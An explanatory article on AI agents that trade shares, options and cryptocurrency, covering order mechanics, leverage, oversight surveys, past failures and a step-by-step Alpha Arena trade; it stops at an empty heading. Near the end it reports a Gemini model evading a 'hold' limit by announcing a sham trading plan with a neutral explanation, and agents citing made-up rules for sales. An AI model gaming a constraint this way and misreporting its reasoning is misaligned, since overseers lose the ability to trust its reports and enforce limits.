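# AI Agents That Trade and Allocate Capital in Share, Options and Cryptocurrency Markets: Risks and Oversight

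## Trading agents and the markets they enter

A trading agent is an AI system that chooses trades to pursue a goal and can place the orders itself. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that gives it market data and access to an account holding real money. The owner states a goal in ordinary words, such as investing about half of $10,000 in chip makers without taking large risks. The agent then reads prices and news, picks something to buy, sends the order, and later decides whether to hold or sell. It may trade shares, options or cryptocurrencies, for a hedge fund or for someone with a phone and a few hundred dollars.

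Computer programs have traded for decades and place a large part of the orders in the major stock markets, so automation alone does not distinguish an AI agent from earlier trading software.

### Agents, algorithms, robo-advisers and chatbots

European law defines algorithmic trading broadly, as trading in which a computer program sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The program need not use AI. A pension fund that has decided to buy 100,000 shares in a company may use a program to time the purchases, splitting the order through the day in proportion to trading volume. Other programs also decide whether to buy or sell. For example, a program might buy a share when its average price over the last 50 days rises above its average over the last 200, and sell when it falls back below it.

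Nobody approves those trades one at a time, so a fixed algorithm can run with as little supervision as any agent. The difference is that its author wrote down the rule, and a reader of the code can work out what it will do tomorrow at a given price. The owner of a trading agent writes down a goal. The model works out the steps, often from material that nobody listed in advance, such as a court ruling or a chief executive's resignation. (An agent that sets the timing and size of its own orders is doing algorithmic trading too, in the legal sense. The contrast is with fixed algorithms.)

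*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes much the same distinction but with stricter criteria. It defines an agentic trading system as one that monitors markets continuously, changes its strategy as conditions change, coordinates with other agents and runs its own risk controls, all in pursuit of objectives that human managers set. Many real systems would not meet this definition. A language model that reads the headlines once a day and buys a share is still a trading agent, even if it never learns from its results or deals with another agent.

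The scheme in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) is more useful for sorting real systems. It divides financial automation into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic), more by how much of the work the machine does than by how sophisticated the model is. The machine-learning generation doesn't fit a simple division between fixed rules and agents. A machine-learning model that forecasts prices follows no rule that a person wrote, but it produces only a forecast, which a trader or other code turns into an order. An agent handles the whole process, from reading information to placing the order.

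FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision, has a category of "trade execution agents" in *Types of AI Agents*, a sheet of observations that creates no new rules. The name can mislead, because "execution" on a trading desk usually means carrying out an order that somebody else has decided on. These agents fit the wider definition of a trading agent above, since they "analyze market conditions, generate trading strategies, and execute transactions" with varying amounts of human oversight.

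A robo-adviser also trades with real money and without asking the customer each time. It gives a new customer a questionnaire on age, goals and tolerance for losses, assigns one of a handful of ready-made portfolios, usually of low-cost funds, and trades to restore the target proportions when price changes have shifted them. The firm's staff chose the portfolios and the rebalancing rule, and a typical robo-adviser has no way to process news such as a merger announcement. A chatbot that only recommends can discuss the merger at length and name a share to buy, but it has no connection to an account, so the customer must enter the order. Connecting the chatbot to the broker's order system would make it a trading agent, even if the underlying language model stayed the same.

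### The path of an order

Suppose the customer with $10,000 holds it at a US broker, and the agent decides to buy 100 shares of a chip maker trading at $50. The agent sends the broker an order over a software connection, giving the share's symbol, the quantity and the order type. A market order accepts whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst acceptable price. The broker's systems run pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. If the order passes, the systems route it to an exchange or to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills retail orders itself.

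An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. An agent's market order for 100 shares might buy 40 at $50.00, another 40 at $50.02 and the last 20 at $50.10. A market's liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and a large company's shares usually have a lot of it. The agent gets confirmation of its purchase within moments, but at that point it has only a contract. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that neither depends on the other to pay, and nets the day's trades against each other. Shares and money change hands on the next business day. Until then, some errors can be undone, because US exchanges can cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices.

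The customer could also have borrowed money to trade with leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money put up for it. Leverage multiplies both gains and losses. With $5,000 of the customer's own money and $5,000 from the broker, the agent can hold $10,000 of shares, and a 10% fall then costs $1,000, or 20% of what the customer put in. Margin is the money that a trader must keep with the broker to cover possible losses. US rules generally require the customer's own stake to stay at or above a quarter of the shares' value, and many brokers ask for more. In this example, the stake reaches a quarter when the shares have fallen by a third, to about $6,667, of which $5,000 is owed to the broker. If the customer adds no money, the broker can close the position by selling the shares, which is called liquidation.

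An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price by a set date. The agent might consider a call, which is a right to buy, on the same chip maker at $55 within a month, priced at $1 a share. Standard US contracts cover 100 shares, so the call costs $100, which is the most its buyer can lose by holding it. If the share price jumps to $80, a seller who does not own the shares must buy them for $8,000 and supply them for $5,500, losing $2,400 after the $100 received. That seller's potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising.

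For that reason, the broker must first approve the account for options, and must separately approve selling them without owning the shares. The agent's order names the share, the expiry date, the fixed price, whether the contract is a right to buy or to sell, and whether the order opens or closes a position. The contract trades on an options exchange. After the trade, the Options Clearing Corporation, the clearing house for US listed options, becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. The $100 is paid on the next business day.

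A share purchase would be complete at this stage, but the option is still open. The clearing house collects margin daily from brokers, who collect it from the customers who sold options, and the amount rises as the share price moves against those customers. The buyer of a US single-stock option can normally exercise it on any day up to expiry. The clearing house then assigns the duty to deliver to a broker whose customers have sold that option, and the broker passes it to one of them. If the option is worth even one cent a share at expiry, the clearing house exercises it automatically unless the holder's broker instructs otherwise. An agent that buys a call for $100 and loses track of it can therefore leave its owner with a $5,500 share purchase.

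A crypto token can change hands with none of these firms involved. Here the customer keeps money in a self-held wallet, software that stores a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from an address on a blockchain. Say the wallet holds $5,000 in a stablecoin, a token that its issuer designs to stay at one dollar, and the agent wants another token at $50. It goes to a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain that holds a pool of both tokens and trades with anyone. In the simplest kind, the program sets prices by keeping the product of the two reserves constant. If the pool holds *D* dollars' worth of stablecoin and *N* of the other token, its quoted price is *D*/*N*, and a buyer who pays in *d* dollars gets an average price, before fees, of

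(*D*/*N*) × (1 + *d*/*D*).

If a pool holds $500,000 and 10,000 tokens, the quoted price is $50, and an agent's $5,000 buys about 99 tokens at $50.50 each. If the pool holds only $50,000 and 1,000 tokens, the quoted price is still $50, but the same $5,000 buys about 91 tokens at $55 each. Liquidity is the size of the pool, and an agent that looks only at the quoted price will pay 10% more than that price in the smaller pool.

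The agent writes a transaction that states how much it pays and the fewest tokens it will accept, signs it with the private key and sends it to the network. Once the computers that run the blockchain include it in a block, which on Ethereum usually takes less than a minute, the program takes the stablecoin and hands over the tokens in a single step. If the price has moved too far, neither leg happens and the wallet still pays a network fee. There is no later settlement date, because execution and settlement are the same event. There is also no broker to reject the order and no exchange official to cancel it. The only checks are those that the owner built into the wallet or the agent's software before the signature. (Many people instead keep crypto with a centralised exchange, a company that holds it for them, and then the path looks more like the one through a broker.)

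Much of the leverage in crypto comes from perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that track an asset's price. Regular payments between buyers and sellers help pull the contract back towards that price. A trader who puts up $1,000 at ten times leverage holds a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall would wipe out the stake. The exchange liquidates the position before that point. If it requires margin of 5% of the position, its software closes the position after a fall of about 5.3%, at any hour of the day or night.

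### What an agent may do without asking

Delegated authority is what an agent may do without asking. It covers which assets the agent may trade, how much money it may use, and whether a person approves each trade. This authority falls roughly into four levels.

With *advice only*, the AI recommends a trade and a person places it. The chatbot works this way, and strictly speaking it is not yet a trading agent. With *approval of each trade*, the agent prepares the complete order and sends it once a person agrees. With *freedom within limits*, it trades by itself within limits that somebody set beforehand, such as only shares in large US companies, no borrowing and no more than $500 a day. With *broad freedom*, it has a goal and an account, and decides which markets to enter and how much to risk.

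An agent's degree of freedom depends on its permissions rather than on its model. Even the most capable model can only give advice if its key can read an account but not trade in it, while a wallet's unrestricted private key gives even the weakest model broad freedom. The danger also depends on how much money is involved. An agent with broad freedom over $200 in an account that cannot borrow puts only that $200 at risk, while a bank's agent that stays within limits may move millions.

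Limits also have to fit the instrument. A spending cap limits losses on shares that the customer pays for in full, because the customer can lose no more than the purchase price, but it does not limit losses from selling options. An agent with a $500 spending cap could sell five of the calls described above, receive $500, and expose the customer to unlimited losses without breaching the cap. Requiring a person to approve each trade would catch this only if that person understands what selling a call means.

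### How far firms let agents trade

The most detailed figures come from a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets. The Bank published it on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators' categories roughly match the four degrees.

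| Degree of delegated authority | Nearest category in the survey | Full-survey respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Approval of each trade | Conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Freedom within limits | Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Broad freedom | Broad autonomy: agents start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

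The percentages add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The match is least exact for conditional autonomy, where a person approves some actions but not necessarily all. The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms.

These percentages cover agents used for any purpose in a financial firm, most commonly office productivity and coding. An agent that sorts invoices by preset rules would count towards the 46%. The figure closest to trading covers sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of respondents, or about nine firms, used agents for such tasks or expected to within a year. In the trade press, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) makes the same contrast. The 86% in its title is the share of firms that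 use AI of any kind.

Professional traders expect this to last. On 20 November 2026, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, published by the trade publication Risk.net, that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. The traders have a stake in this forecast because it concerns their own jobs, but the policies of large firms are consistent with it. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from 13 November. Two weeks later, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, described another survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production.

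In July 2026, Almazora (2026) wrote in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that major US banks were assigning autonomous agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. This doesn't necessarily contradict the points above, because an agent can have a role in trading without the authority to trade, for example by gathering research for a trader.

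The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in Britain. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but different meanings of "autonomy" probably explain more. If the term covers every agent that acts within preset rules, the comparable British figure is at least 46%, and most of the gap disappears. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a global survey in which around 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon suspects that these are mostly financial-technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in, so their agents would also act within preset limits.

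In April 2026, Gong judged "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly constrained executors of trades. The evidence from the autumn fits that view well for large regulated firms.

A survey of firms is much less informative about everyone else, because it does not count customers who link an agent to a personal brokerage account. *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (中财网, 2026) reports that Robinhood now offers this as a product, while Schwab and several large banks restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. The survey also leaves out owners of self-held wallets, who can give an agent the private key without asking any firm.

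## Why markets are a hard place to hand decisions to an AI

The large firms that keep AI away from the final decision to trade would still have reason to do so with a very good model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the market determines how much each mistake costs and how long anyone has to notice it.

### Speed

The best-documented failure of high-speed automated trading did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to old code on a single server.

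Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it reached the full amount. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight updated the router with new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

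The server had 212 small customer orders to fill, but it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the open, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display that limit, and nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

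Agents built on language models decide far more slowly than Knight's router. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of published agent designs, found that TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision. In that system, several language models act as analysts, traders and risk managers. Four minutes gives a person time to review each decision, but it is too slow for responding to a sudden fall in prices. Once the agent has decided, ordinary trading software can still send the orders in milliseconds.

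A large group of agents can also make more decisions than people can review. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. Each agent made a decision only every four or five minutes, but together they made 7.5 million decisions, about 250 a minute.

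### Leverage

Suppose an agent has permission to sell put options, which give the buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, the strike. The agent sells 10 puts, each covering 100 shares, at a strike of $100 and for $2 a share, so its owner receives $2,000. If the share price is above $100 at expiry, the buyer has no reason to use the puts and the agent's owner keeps the $2,000 as profit. If the price is $80, the owner must pay $100 each for 1,000 shares worth $80 each, a loss of $18,000 after subtracting the $2,000 received. If the shares become worthless, the loss is $98,000.

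The arithmetic is simpler for a perpetual future. At a leverage of *L*, a price move of 1/*L* in the wrong direction wipes out the whole margin, so at ten times leverage, as in the earlier example, the figure is 10%. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) notes that some crypto exchanges offer up to 125 times leverage, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for stock-index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. At 125 times, a move of 0.8% wipes out the margin, and Bitcoin moves that much on most days.

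An exchange can liquidate a position in time only if it finds someone to trade with. In Chitra's example, a trader puts up $1,000 in margin for a $10,000 position, and the exchange plans to liquidate the position if the price falls 9%. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the position loses $1,200. The margin covers $1,000 of the loss, and the exchange has to cover the other $200.

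Leverage makes the path of the price matter, as well as where it ends up. If a token falls 10% at noon and recovers by evening, someone who owns it outright has lost nothing, but an agent holding it at ten times leverage has lost its entire stake. Perpetual futures also involve regular payments between buyers and sellers. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that an agent that ignores these payments can be right about the token and still lose money on the contract.

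A record of success may encourage more borrowing. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) argued that as more money follows a successful strategy, traders need more leverage to maintain its returns. He cited the precedent of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel-winning founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. Hall was describing a possible future for AI traders and said he did not see these risks in the market at the time.

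### Trades that cannot be undone

A mistaken trade is harder to undo than a deleted file, which a coding agent can usually restore from a backup. Knight could not hand back its unwanted shares. Exchanges can cancel plainly mispriced trades, but this helped little because they did so in just six stocks that day. To get out of any other trade, a trader has to make the opposite one at whatever price is then available. In the event Barton and colleagues describe, every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again lost about 4.5% even if the price had not moved.

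In the developers' tests before the launch, the agents made an error that would have been expensive to reverse in live trading. The price of one token crashed during a planned event whose rules entitled holders to compensation. The agents misread the crash and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The developers then added an explanation of the payout to the agents' instructions, ahead of the news of the price fall. They could make that correction between tests, but the sales would have stood on a live blockchain.

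### Counterparties who profit from errors

Every trade has another party, so if an agent pays too much, the seller gains. Some firms specialise in finding such opportunities. Hall describes high-frequency algorithms that predict other traders' orders from the order book, or submit small orders to see how others respond. Against such opponents, an otherwise harmless habit can lose money. Barton and colleagues found that some of their test agents treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have bought just before them.

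On a public blockchain, opponents can often see a transaction before it takes effect, so they may not have to predict it. Zhu and Cai note that other traders can reorder pending transactions or surround them with their own. Take the larger pool from the earlier example, where $5,000 buys about 99 tokens, and suppose the agent is willing to accept as few as 94 to make sure its order goes through. Another trader can buy first, pushing the price up until the agent's order yields only 94 tokens, and sell immediately afterwards. The agent pays about $53 a token instead of $50.50, and most of the difference goes to the other trader. The minimum that the agent set determines how much it can lose in this way.

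More speculatively, Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices, accidental or deliberate, could flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell", much as tiny changes to a picture can fool an image-recognition model. Researchers showed in 2014 that changes invisible to people could make such a model label a panda a gibbon with high confidence. Anyone looking at the picture can spot that error, but a trader who sees the model's signal flip has no such check, because the model may have detected something real in the prices.

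### Orders that move the price they respond to

In the smaller pool from the earlier example, where the quoted price was $50, the agent's $5,000 bought about 91 tokens. The pool now holds $55,000 and 909 tokens, and its quoted price has risen to $60.50. At that price the agent's tokens are worth $5,500, an apparent profit of 10% that comes entirely from its own order.

The token still trades at $50 elsewhere, so other traders sell to the pool until its price is back at $50. If the agent then sells, it receives only $4,167, a loss of $833 before fees, even though the token's price in the wider market never changed. The $833 goes to the traders who bring the pool's price back into line after each of the agent's two trades.

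Large stock markets absorb far bigger orders, but big enough orders can still move prices. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight Capital's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. An agent that treats a rising price as a reason to buy could push the price up with its own purchases and then buy more in response.

This makes agents difficult to test on past prices. As Zhu and Cai explain, historical data cannot show what would have happened after a large order that nobody placed, and simulations commonly assume that the agent's orders have no effect on the price. A strategy that works with $10,000 may therefore fail with $10 million. A strategy may also stop working because others adopt it. Zhu and Cai cite Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026), who found that ChatGPT's reading of news headlines helped predict share prices, but less so as use of the technology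 spread.

### Telling skill from luck

A coding agent can test its program and find out within seconds whether it works, but a trading agent's profit or loss may be almost no evidence of whether its decision was good. The Sharpe ratio can be used to estimate how long it takes to find out. It is a strategy's average annual return above the return on a safe asset, such as short-term government debt, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, which measures how much they vary from year to year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

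Averaging over more years reduces the noise, but slowly. If the standard deviation is σ, the typical error in an average over *T* years is σ/√*T*. A common test requires the average to be at least two typical errors above zero, which a strategy with no skill would achieve by luck about once in 40 attempts. For a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is *S*, the record needed is roughly

*T* = (2/*S*)² years.

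That gives 16 years for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 4 years for a ratio of 1. Over a single year, a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 does worse than the safe asset nearly a third of the time, while a strategy with no skill beats the safe asset half the time.

Recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait, because each day's return is much noisier relative to its average. Making more decisions doesn't shorten it either if they are bets on the same few assets. In a 21-day event like the one Barton and colleagues studied, an agent would need a Sharpe ratio above 8 to pass the test. If none of the 3,505 agents had any skill, about 80 would still be expected to pass by luck. Zhu and Cai warn that the same problem arises when researchers try many prompts, models and time periods, then report the best result.

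ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so an agent built on it could have at most about four years of live results. OpenAI has replaced the underlying model several times since then. Tests on older prices can give a longer record, but the model may have learned from its training data what happened next.

The formula also assumes that returns vary in much the same way throughout, which isn't true of selling options. An agent that sells the puts described above every month might collect $2,000 a month for eight months without a loss, which would look like great skill. One fall to $80 would then cost $18,000, more than it had earned.

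An owner who waits for profits to reveal bad reasoning may wait for years. Barton and colleagues found faults by reading what the agents wrote about their decisions. In one set of tests before launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the agents had made up. Rewording the instructions cut this to 3%.

### How shares, options and crypto differ

These problems are more severe in some markets than in others. Zhu and Cai argue that a test on shares cannot validate a strategy for perpetual futures. The table compares US-listed shares and options with crypto.

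| | Shares | Options | Crypto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | Main session 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time on weekdays, with some trading outside it | Mostly the same main session | All day, every day |
| Halts | Pauses in one share or the whole market after large moves | Trading stops when the underlying share is halted | No common halt; each exchange sets its own rules |
| Leverage | Usually up to about 2 times for a retail purchase with borrowed money | Built into the contract; a seller can lose many times the price received | None on an outright purchase; up to 125 times on some perpetual futures |
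| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices | Exchanges can cancel or adjust clearly mistaken trades | Blockchain trades are final; a centralised exchange may choose to compensate customers |
| Between trader and market | Broker, exchange and clearing house | Broker, exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation | Often one company in all these roles; on a decentralised exchange, only software |

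The liquidations of 10 October 2025 illustrate the last column. That day, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China and export controls on software. Bitcoin, which had reached a record high days earlier, fell by more than 12%, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025). PYMNTS's *Tariff Threat Triggers Record $19 Billion in Crypto Liquidations* cites figures from the data firm Coinglass showing that, by late that night, exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to over 1.6 million traders, including more than $7 billion in a single hour. About $16.8 billion of the total was in bets on rising prices, according to Blockworks, which also quoted Coinglass as saying that the true total was probably much higher.

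One liquidation can trigger another. To close a bet on a rising price, the exchange has to sell. If few buyers are waiting, the sale pushes the price down and leaves the next trader short of margin. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) describes the October 2025 crash on Hyperliquid, a large exchange for perpetual futures, as a predictable result of thin order books. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) uses the exchange's public records to reconstruct about $2.1 billion of liquidations there between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. An agent that takes four minutes per decision could have made about three decisions in that time. It was after 5 p.m. in New York and the main stock session had closed, but crypto trades around the clock. It also lacks automatic trading halts, as FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes.

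Some traders who had correctly bet on a fall also lost their positions. When liquidations raise too little to pay the winners, an exchange may forcibly close winning positions and use part of their profits to cover the gap, which is called auto-deleveraging. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed. An agent can therefore lose a position without placing an order. Suppose an agent owns $10,000 of a token and has bet $10,000 on a fall, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet partway through a crash, the agent is exposed to the rest of the fall, at least until its next decision.

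Clearing houses for traditional derivatives can also make surviving members share losses. Chitra notes that they generally do this manually, that disputes can go to court, and that only member firms pay. Crypto exchanges apply the rule immediately, and to small traders as well. Chitra and colleagues explain that if an exchange waited, traders could withdraw their money before it had allocated the losses.

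Compensation was largely up to the exchanges. On Binance, the largest, the token ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Binance said years-old limit orders had contributed to some of the steepest falls. It paid about $283 million to users affected when three other assets lost their intended value on the exchange, as The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported. Two days later it promised another $300 million for liquidated customers and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

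### The protections that markets already have

There is still a good case that markets are among the better places to let an agent act. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that US and EU trading rules already require risk limits before orders go out, kill switches that stop a system from trading, surveillance for manipulation and comprehensive records. An agent that answers a company's email or edits its code usually faces no comparable rules. An agent's holdings are also priced throughout the day, so a large loss soon becomes visible, whereas bad legal advice may go unnoticed for years. An owner can cap the possible loss in advance, as with the $200 account described earlier, but it is much harder to cap the damage from an agent that sends messages in its owner's name.

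Trading firms also have long experience of supervising machines. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes oversight that ranges from automatic checks within milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly rule updates. Many of the rules followed major disruptions, such as the crash of May 2010, which led to new circuit breakers. Responsibility is also fairly clear. Hall points out that regulators already hold trading managers to account for what their algorithms do, although offences that require intent are harder to apply to an AI agent.

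The event that Barton and colleagues ran offers some evidence that hard limits can work with language models. Software outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a price tolerance and a list of permitted tokens, and the agents could not withdraw users' money. Of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. That figure measures how reliably the system carried out orders, not whether the trades were wise.

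Knight's losses happened even though the SEC had adopted its rule on such controls in 2010 and Knight had several in place on the day. One capped the prices of orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the losses, because those had arrived before the market opened. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Agents may also fit existing rules poorly. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that firms' frameworks for managing model risk assume a fixed algorithm that can be validated once, while an agent's behaviour may keep changing. The academic designs that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined had a more basic gap, since none fully described hard limits outside the language model. If one of these agents traded through a US broker, the broker's own checks would still apply to its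 orders, but a decentralised exchange would have no such checks.

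## How an agent decides on a trade, and how well agents have traded

Alpha Arena is a contest run by the research company Nof1 in which language models trade real money without human help. In its first season, which began in October 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. Nof1's post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one trade, including the data the agent received, its written reasoning and the order it sent.

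The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent the model a new prompt and carried out whatever trade it chose. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, the model chose to buy Bitcoin.

### One trade, step by step

The agent received only numerical data. For each of six coins, the prompt gave recent prices, trading volume and standard indicators at three-minute and four-hour intervals. It also listed the agent's cash and open positions. Nof1 deliberately left out news, so the models had to infer market sentiment from prices.

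Even correct data can mislead a model. In early tests, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes about the order, so a rising price looked like a falling one. Which data a prompt includes can also affect what agents trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in more than 500 agents that users set up to trade on Hyperliquid between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The agents' prompts showed the three coins that had risen most, but not the fourth. Agents picked the third coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although market conditions for the two were much the same.

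Claude had almost no memory. Each prompt repeated Claude's exit plans for its open positions, but not its earlier reasoning or past trades. Other designs store much more. Aldridge and colleagues describe FinMem, which has a layered memory. It stores daily news in a shallow layer, quarterly reports in an intermediate one and annual reports in a deep one, then retrieves what seems relevant to the decision. Zhu and Cai warn that this kind of memory can leave an agent relying on market conditions that have passed.

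A model can also misinterpret its own notes. In one of Nof1's tests, a small Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47, although a 0.5% gain would have required a price of about 4,486. The model later detected the mismatch and held the position instead of taking the profit.

In its analysis of the Bitcoin trade, Claude wrote that the price was breaking upwards with strong momentum and recovering from "oversold" on the four-hour scale. Traders usually call an asset oversold when its relative strength index, which compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale of 0 to 100, is below 30. The lowest of the ten readings in Claude's prompt was 35.8. The prompt also showed Bitcoin's shorter-term average price below its longer-term average, a common sign of a falling market, but Claude's analysis did not mention this. The trade made money, so its result did not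 reveal these weaknesses.

Some systems divide the analysis among several agents. In TradingAgents, the system that takes four minutes per decision, analysts argue for and against a trade before a trader and a risk manager consider it. Debate can expose one-sided reasoning, but Zhu and Cai note that agents built on the same model may just agree with each other. They recommend comparing such a system with a single agent that has the same model, data and computing budget. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the debate or from the extra computing.

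Claude then committed 40% of its available cash, about $3,323, as margin at 20 times leverage, which produced a position of about $67,000 in an account worth $10,259. It set a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically if the price fell to $106,361. That was only 1.5% below the purchase price of $108,026, but a fall that far would have cost about $1,030, or a tenth of the account. Bitcoin had recently been moving by more than $1,100 within a typical four-hour period, so ordinary fluctuations could have triggered the stop.

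Barton and colleagues found that position sizing was the largest defect in their fleet. They sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the coin's price had been fluctuating. Median leverage was five times in every group, although prices fluctuated 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. An owner's risk setting influenced leverage far more than market conditions did. In the calmest group, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile. These figures probably understate the danger, because the simulation liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have.

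The team also tried prompts that required agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents complied on 45% of new trades but still chose the same sizes. Trades with the calculation were liquidated more often (5.8%) than those without it (1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents mostly stated the figure when they were already taking an aggressive position.

To place the trade, Claude returned a short block of structured text naming the coin, the direction, a quantity of 0.62 Bitcoin, the leverage, the stop-loss and a profit target of $111,000. Nof1's software converted this into an order. A wrong unit or an ambiguous ticker symbol can turn a sensible decision into a bad trade, so Zhu and Cai recommend that ordinary code check every quantity and the identity of every asset. The market can also move while the model is generating its response. Claude paid $43.50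 more per Bitcoin than the price in its prompt, which slightly increased the amount it stood to lose.

In the final step, Claude reviewed the position 443 times over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, looking at new data and deciding to hold each time. The price then crossed $111,000, which triggered an automatic sale. The gain was about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account, from a price rise of less than 3%.

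Automatic exits might also have helped the agents that Barton and colleagues studied. About 43% of the agents' positions showed a gain of at least 3% at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss. The team calculated that fixed exit rules would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points.

In one test, Nof1 limited models to three "hold" decisions in a row. The internal reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash included complaints about the limit, but the model then announced a new trading plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and a supervisor who read only the explanation would have missed it.

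### Allocating a whole portfolio

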